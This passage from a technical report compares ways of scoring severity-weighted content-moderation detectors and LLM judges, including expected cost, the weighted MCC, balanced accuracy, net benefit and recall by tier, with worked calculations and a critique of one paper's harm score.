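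A random sample must be large to contain enough severe content to test a detector. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 5% of critical items takes 59 critical items with no misses, and showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes 299. If five items in 1,000 are critical, as in the running example, a random sample would need about 12,000 items for the first test and 60,000 for the second (own calculation).

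Test designers can avoid this by including a larger share of severe cases than ordinary traffic would supply. They then need to give each item a harm weight, which expresses how bad an error on it would be, and a sampling correction, which is the number of items in ordinary traffic that it represents. The product of the two is the weight that enters the confusion matrix.

The test set in the table has 100 harmful items and represents the same traffic as the original example, but the number of items in each tier is set in proportion to that tier's total harm weight (own calculation).

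| Tier | Items per 100 harmful items in traffic | Items in the test set | Sampling correction | Harm weight | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80 | 11 | 7.3 | 1 | 7.3 |
| Serious | 15 | 21 | 0.71 | 10 | 7.1 |
| Critical | 5 | 68 | 0.074 | 100 | 7.4 |

Every item now has nearly the same combined weight, so the effective number of harmful items is almost 100 instead of 10. The test measures the same weighted recall as before, but much more precisely.

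This design suits only one set of weights. If the platform later adopted weights of 1, 2 and 3, the effective number would fall to 25, because the test set contains so few mild items. When the weights are in dispute, roughly equal numbers of items in each tier would be safer, giving an effective number of 65 with the steep weights and 69 with the gentle ones (own calculation).

Without the sampling correction, severity would be counted twice, once through the number of items and again through the weights. In the designed test set, critical items would then make up 97% of the harmful weight instead of 68%. The benign items need corrections too, especially if the designers added many difficult ones, such as pleas for help.

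Publishing only the combined weight would also make it hard to update, because the harm weight should change when a platform changes its policy and the sampling correction should change when the platform's traffic changes. A reader who sees only a weight of 7.3 cannot tell whether it belongs to a mild item with a large sampling correction or a severe item with a small one. The reader also cannot calculate ordinary recall, which requires the sampling correction alone.

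The correction can adjust the mix of severity tiers, but it can't fix differences between test items and real content within a tier. For BingoGuard's test set, chat models rewrote harmful answers to fit each level, and people then checked the results. More than a quarter of the responses are at level 4, the worst level, but that share reflects how the researchers built the test set, not how often such responses occur. If real level-4 responses are harder to recognise than the ones in the test set, adjusting their share will not correct for that.

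Designers also have to estimate how common each tier is, usually from a random sample. Finding five critical items among 1,000 is compatible with a true rate from about 1.6 to 11.6 per 1,000. An error in that rate affects the score in the same way as an error in the harm weight. At the lower end of the range, critical items in the running example would have a total weight of about 160 instead of 500. B would still lead A if the detectors' recall in each tier stayed the same (own calculation).

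## Would another measure judge the detectors better?

Expected cost is a better guide than the weighted MCC whenever a platform can say how many false alarms a missed item is worth. The two measures often agree, but the weighted MCC can give the top rank to a detector that would do more harm than having no detector. If a platform can only rank harmful items against each other, it can set every detector to the same false-positive rate. Expected cost, balanced accuracy and the weighted MCC then all rank the detectors in the same order.

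### Expected cost

With severity weights, a detector's expected cost is the total weight of its errors divided by the number of items. In the running example, this is 0.452 for Detector A and 0.046 for Detector B.

Such figures are hard to interpret alone, because they depend on the units and on how much harmful content there is. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* therefore divides the cost by that of the best blanket decision, which is either to flag everything or to flag nothing. In terms of weights,

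**normalised cost = (harmful weight missed + benign weight flagged) / (total harmful weight or total benign weight, whichever is smaller)**

A perfect detector scores 0, and one that scores above 1 is worse than the best blanket decision. In the running example, flagging nothing would cost 730 and flagging everything would cost 900, so A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.06 (own calculation). Speech researchers have long used this kind of measure to evaluate speaker and language recognition systems, but it is rare elsewhere in machine learning.

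*No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (Ferrer, 2025) argues that expected cost should replace both the MCC and F-scores. Its case against the MCC starts from the identity in the first section, where the MCC equals informedness (recall minus the false-positive rate) times a square root. Informedness is also 1 minus twice the balanced error, which is the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate. The square root grows as the share flagged moves away from one half, so if two detectors have the same balanced error, the MCC favours the one whose share flagged is further from one half. Ferrer objects that flagging a lot or a little is neither good nor bad in itself.

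Two more invented detectors show the effect. The test set holds 500 units of harmful weight and 500 of benign weight (own calculation).

| | Harmful weight missed | Benign weight flagged | Total errors | Normalised cost | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector F | 120 | 120 | 240 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Detector G | 250 | 0 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

G's errors weigh more in total than F's, but G has the higher weighted MCC. To match G's score with errors split evenly, F would have to cut its total error weight from 240 to about 211.

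G's flags are always right, and a defender of the MCC could count that in G's favor. But the usual argument for the MCC is that a high score requires high recall, high precision and equally good results on their counterparts for benign items. F scores 0.76 on all four measures. G scores 1 on two of them, but only 0.67 of the weight it leaves unflagged is benign, and its recall is only 0.50. G therefore has the higher MCC even though it misses half of the harmful weight.

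The effect is larger for weak detectors. In a table of invented results on balanced data, *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* compares a detector that misclassifies 45% of each class with one that misclassifies 90% of one class and none of the other. Their balanced errors are equal, but their MCCs are 0.10 and 0.23 respectively. When the two error rates add up to 10%, the MCC is 0.90 however they are split. The paper adds that a detector with very lopsided decisions on balanced data probably has a badly set threshold, so a developer could improve it easily. This might be a reason to keep working on Detector G, but not to deploy it as it is.

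### A detector that costs more than none

F and G differ only slightly because harmful and benign content have equal total weight in that example. When the totals differ, disagreement also arises because the balanced error gives the miss rate and the false-positive rate equal importance, whatever the items weigh. Lombardo and colleagues show that measures which rebalance the classes agree with the total harm from errors only if a miss is as bad as N false alarms, where N is the number of benign items per harmful item. On traffic with 1% harmful content, a miss would have to be as bad as 99 false alarms.

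The table applies a lower weight, 7 for each harmful question, to the medical benchmark from the section on published results. It assumes 10,000 questions, 100 of them harmful, and uses the false-positive rates in the benchmark paper's main table (own calculation).

| | Harmful questions missed | Benign questions blocked | Total cost | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1.4 | 733 | 742 | 0.66 |
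| OpenAI moderation | 54 | 20 | 398 | 0.64 |
| No detector | 100 | 0 | 700 | 0 |

Llama Guard has the higher weighted MCC, although its weighted errors total nearly twice those of OpenAI's model and more than those from letting every harmful question through. The same thing happens at a weight of 6 with the false-positive rates in the paper's appendix.

Under the weighted MCC, these detectors have a crossover weight of 6.2. Under expected cost, the crossover weight always equals the number of extra false alarms per extra catch, which is 13.6 here. The two measures rank these detectors the same way when the weight is below 6.2 or above 13.6.

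### Does the defence of the MCC survive the weights?

Defenders of the MCC can point to its fixed scale, its chance baseline, and that it can be used without first deciding how much each kind of error matters. Gösgens and colleagues provide the best theoretical support. They list properties that a good measure should have and prove that no measure can have them all, but the MCC belongs to a family of measures that have all but one.

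Expected cost can also have a convenient fixed scale. Normalised cost has fixed points at 0 and 1 but no fixed upper limit. The weighted accuracy that Lombardo and colleagues propose runs from 0 to 1 and ranks detectors by cost when every error of the same type has the same cost.

MCC has the advantage of a fixed chance baseline. Random flagging always has an MCC of about 0, while its normalised cost is at least 1 on average and depends on the share flagged. In the running example, the normalised cost is 1.00 for flagging nothing, 1.12 for tossing a coin and 1.23 for flagging everything (own calculation). A normalised cost above 1 therefore doesn't distinguish a detector that has learned nothing from one that has learned a lot but flags too readily, such as Llama Guard in the table above.

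Informedness makes that distinction better than the MCC. Chicco and colleagues illustrate this with students who copy a known share of the answers to a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. Informedness equals the share copied, however many answers are "yes". The MCC differs from that share when the students answer "yes" too often or too rarely. Chicco and colleagues otherwise favour the MCC, but they conclude that only informedness and balanced accuracy reliably measure how close a classifier is to guessing.

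The remaining argument against expected cost is that people may disagree about how much each error should count. This has some force for the ordinary MCC, but a severity-weighted MCC already requires a weight for each harmful and benign item, and expected cost needs those same weights. Anyone who has given a critical item a weight of 100 and a false alarm a weight of 1 gains nothing by using a formula that departs from those weights.

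The error weights do not have to be exact either. Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, argue from decision theory that a sound measure must add up the four cells of the confusion matrix, each multiplied by a value that suits the problem. The MCC and balanced accuracy do not have this form, so they always lead to some wrong choices that a sound measure would avoid. According to Dyrland and colleagues, they lead to more wrong choices than a sum with moderately wrong values. In the medical example, if the true weight of a harmful question is 7, expected cost still selects OpenAI's model when the evaluator wrongly uses 13, while the weighted MCC selects Llama Guard even with the correct weight.

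People who can't say how many false alarms a miss is worth may still be able to compare outcomes. Lombardo and colleagues suggest asking them to rank a few imaginary classifiers. Suppose 5% of items are positive, and someone thinks flagging everything is worse than misclassifying 60% of each class. They would also rather catch every positive and wrongly flag 60% of the negatives than flag nothing. These two answers imply that they consider one miss as bad as 11.4 to 12.7 false alarms (own conversion of the published weights).

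The defence does hold for a scale that orders harmful items but says nothing about benign ones. Normalising the weights within each class then gives a usable weighted MCC, although the formula still implicitly sets a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. Reporting the ratio at which the detectors' ranking changes would be more transparent. For example, Detector D is better than Detector C once a miss is more than 2.4 times as harmful as a false alarm at a prevalence of 0.1, or more than 26 times as harmful at a prevalence of 0.01 (own calculation). Readers can compare those figures with their own view of the harm.

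### Balanced accuracy and the choice of a judge

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for a task close to moderation. The task is choosing judges, the models or people that label whether chatbot responses break a policy. Developers use these judges to estimate and compare how often different chatbots break the policy, not to block responses.

If a chatbot's true violation rate is x, the judge will report

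reported rate = recall × x + false-positive rate × (1 − x)

False positives raise the reported rate of harmful content for every chatbot. The reported difference between two chatbots is the true difference multiplied by the judge's informedness, which is its recall minus its false-positive rate. A judge with an informedness of 0.6 reports a true difference of 10 percentage points as 6. Balanced accuracy is informedness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it ranks judges by how much of the true difference they preserve.

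Collot and colleagues give two cases, each with 1,000 labelled responses. They did not test the MCC, so the last column was calculated for this report from the published rates.

| Violation rate | Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | first | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 8.3% | second | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
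| 20% | first | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 20% | second | 0.20 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

In both cases, the second judge has higher accuracy and the first has higher balanced accuracy. The MCC is slightly higher for the first judge in the first case and clearly higher for the second judge in the second case.

In that second case, there is a stronger case for the MCC if the developers want to detect a small difference between chatbots. They estimate each violation rate from a limited number of responses, so chance variation matters as well as the size of the reported difference. This variation is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the reported rate. Dividing informedness by √(q(1 − q)) gives the MCC divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true violation rate, which is the same for every judge. The MCC therefore ranks judges by how reliably they reveal a small difference, provided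 the evaluator calculates it at the violation rate of the chatbots being compared (own derivation). Here, the first judge would need about 34% more responses than the second to be equally reliable.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 comparisons, each with three judges and five chatbots. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ordered the chatbots best 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. This is good evidence against accuracy and F1, but the simulation didn't include the MCC, so it doesn't show whether balanced accuracy is the better of the two. The simulation also drew each judge's recall and false-positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than chance, and they were easier to tell apart than real candidates would be.

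Balanced accuracy is attractive for judging severity-weighted detectors because its weighted form, the average of the two classes' weighted recalls, does not depend on weighted prevalence. Detectors C and D each have the same recall in every tier, so they score 0.895 and 0.95 at any average weight and any prevalence, whereas the weighted MCC reverses their order as harmful items gain weight. A and B score 0.69 and 0.97 (own calculation).

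This stability makes scores from different test sets comparable, but it can mislead a platform choosing a detector for live traffic. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* points out that balanced accuracy is equivalent to an expected cost in which errors on rarer classes are weighted more heavily. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, a miss counts as much as 999 false alarms. D would therefore score higher than C on balanced accuracy, although it would raise about 266 more false alarms for each additional harmful item it caught (own calculation).

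### Net benefit and disputed prices

Medical researchers often use net benefit, which counts the cases a test finds and subtracts its false alarms at a stated exchange rate:

**net benefit = (hits − false alarms × t / (1 − t)) / all items**

Here t is the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile. A doctor who would treat at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false alarm cancels a ninth of a hit. For the 10,000 medical questions, a weight of 7 corresponds to a t of 0.125. Net benefit multiplied by the number of questions is then 43 for OpenAI's model, −6 for Llama Guard and 0 for no detector (own calculation). OpenAI's model is therefore as useful as a detector that catches 43 harmful questions with no false alarms.

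Net benefit is expected cost in another form, so the two always rank detectors the same way on the same items. With severity included, net benefit is the harmful weight caught minus the benign weight flagged. It needs no separate exchange rate between hits and false alarms, because the weights already include one.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) deals with cases in which nobody agrees on t. It starts from the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The score equals the average loss over all values of t from 0 to 1, if the user always acts at the threshold suited to each value. Critics have objected that no doctor would consider most of those values.

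Flores and colleagues therefore average only over a plausible range. An evaluator raises every prediction below the range to the range's lower end and lowers every prediction above it to the upper end. The evaluator then calculates the Brier score, subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment, and divides the result by the width of the range.

They tried this on models that predict breast cancer risk. Guidelines recommend preventive drugs once the risk reaches 1.66%, 2% or 3%, depending on the source. One model, adjusted to work well near 2%, had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the other three. But for thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it had the lowest average loss, about 18% below the others, so a hospital that chose by the ordinary score would have rejected the most useful model for this decision.

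For moderation, a platform that considers one miss as bad as 10 to 100 false alarms would average over thresholds from about 1% to 9%. The method needs scores that users can treat as probabilities, but many guard models return only a decision. It also weights every missed positive equally in a given scenario, so it would need further work to cover both insults and threats in one score.

If a detector's decisions are fixed, averaging over different weights for a miss adds little. The cost of its errors rises linearly with that weight, so the average cost equals the cost at the average weight. The cost curves in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised* are more informative. They plot each classifier's normalised cost against a single quantity that combines the class mix with the error weights. Each classifier is a straight line, and the classifier with the lower cost changes where two lines cross.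 In an example with credit applications, a full decision tree has a lower cost than a one-question tree below about 0.45 and a higher cost above it.

With severity weights, the horizontal axis is weighted prevalence. The lines for C and D cross at 0.21, while the weighted MCC switches to D at 0.18 (own calculation). When recall varies by tier, changing the ratios between tier weights also moves the lines, so each severity scale needs its own graph.

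### Recall by tier at a fixed false-positive rate

A platform can also compare detectors without weights by setting each detector's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of benign items, then reporting recall for each severity tier. A and B already have the same false-positive rate of 2%, so their results can be put in a table without adjusting the thresholds.

| | Mild | Serious | Critical |
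|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95% | 80% | 20% |
| Detector B | 78% | 93% | 100% |

The table shows immediately what is wrong with A, which no single score can do, but it may not settle which detector is better. A leads on mild content and B on the other two tiers, so someone still has to decide which tiers matter more. Collot and colleagues reject reporting a pair of rates for each judge for the same reason, and a table with three or four tiers leaves even more room for disagreement.

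Holding the false-positive rate fixed removes most of the disagreement between measures. If every detector flags the same benign weight, the one that catches the largest share of the harmful weight has the lowest expected cost and the highest net benefit, weighted balanced accuracy and weighted MCC (own derivation). The only open question is how the tiers compare with one another.

Practical constraints, such as review capacity, can set the limit on false alarms. If a platform gets a million harmless posts a day and its team can review 10,000 of them, the false-positive rate can be at most about 1%. A limit set this way is easier to justify than a weight for each wrongly blocked post. But the detectors may rank differently at another limit, so the comparison is worth repeating at two or three.

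The test set must also contain enough benign items to set the threshold accurately. With 900 benign items, a false-alarm rate of 1% means nine false alarms, and the true rate could be between about 0.5% and 1.9% (own calculation). Detectors that return only a yes or no can't be adjusted to a common false-alarm rate.

### The Expected Harm Score

*Harm-Asymmetric Selective Moderation*, by Mathur, Chakraborty and colleagues, defines an Expected Harm Score, which adds up the severity weights of misclassified posts and divides by the number of posts. Errors on cyberstalking and revenge porn have a weight of 3, those on doxing and sexual harassment 2, and those on slut-shaming 1. Posts sent to human reviewers add nothing to the score.

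All 380 test posts belong to one of the five kinds of bullying, so the test measures whether a system can tell these kinds apart, not whether it can detect bullying. False alarms on harmless posts cannot occur. A system could also reach a perfect score of 0 by sending every post to a person.

The published results contain errors too. The paper gives the system's score as 0.0184 under three different sets of weights, on the grounds that the system made no automated errors on the two most severe categories. Elsewhere, it reports one such error on a cyberstalking post. The score fits that error plus two on sexual harassment, since (3 + 2 + 2) / 380 = 0.0184. The score should then have been 0.0079 with equal weights and 0.0237 with a weight of 5 for the most severe categories (own calculation).

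Mathur and colleagues also report an impossible result. A system with one threshold for all categories scores 0.0184 when people review 29.2% of posts, but a worse 0.0211 when people review 41.3%. Raising a single threshold sends more posts to reviewers and can only remove automated errors, so the score should not get worse. The claimed 12.6% advantage over such a system at equal workload depends on the 0.0211 figure. These results are not sound enough to count as evidence for severity weighting. Adding benign posts and a penalty for false alarms would fix the formula, but would turn it into expected cost.

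### Which measure answers which question

The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know and can supply.

| Question | Measure | What the evaluator must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Which detector would do the least harm in use? | Expected cost or net benefit | Harm weights for both classes, and the mix of live traffic |
| Does the answer depend on a disputed price? | Cost curve, or a score averaged over a range if detectors output probabilities | A plausible range of prices |
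| Which detector catches the worst content for a tolerable number of false alarms? | Recall by tier at a fixed false-positive rate | A limit on false alarms |
| How well does a detector separate the classes, whatever their mix? | Weighted balanced accuracy | Weights within each class |
| Which judge best reveals a small difference between two chatbots? | Ordinary MCC | The chatbots' approximate violation rate |
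| How closely do decisions follow the labels when severe items count for more and false alarms have no agreed price? | Weighted MCC, normalised within classes | Weights within each class, and the mix of live traffic |
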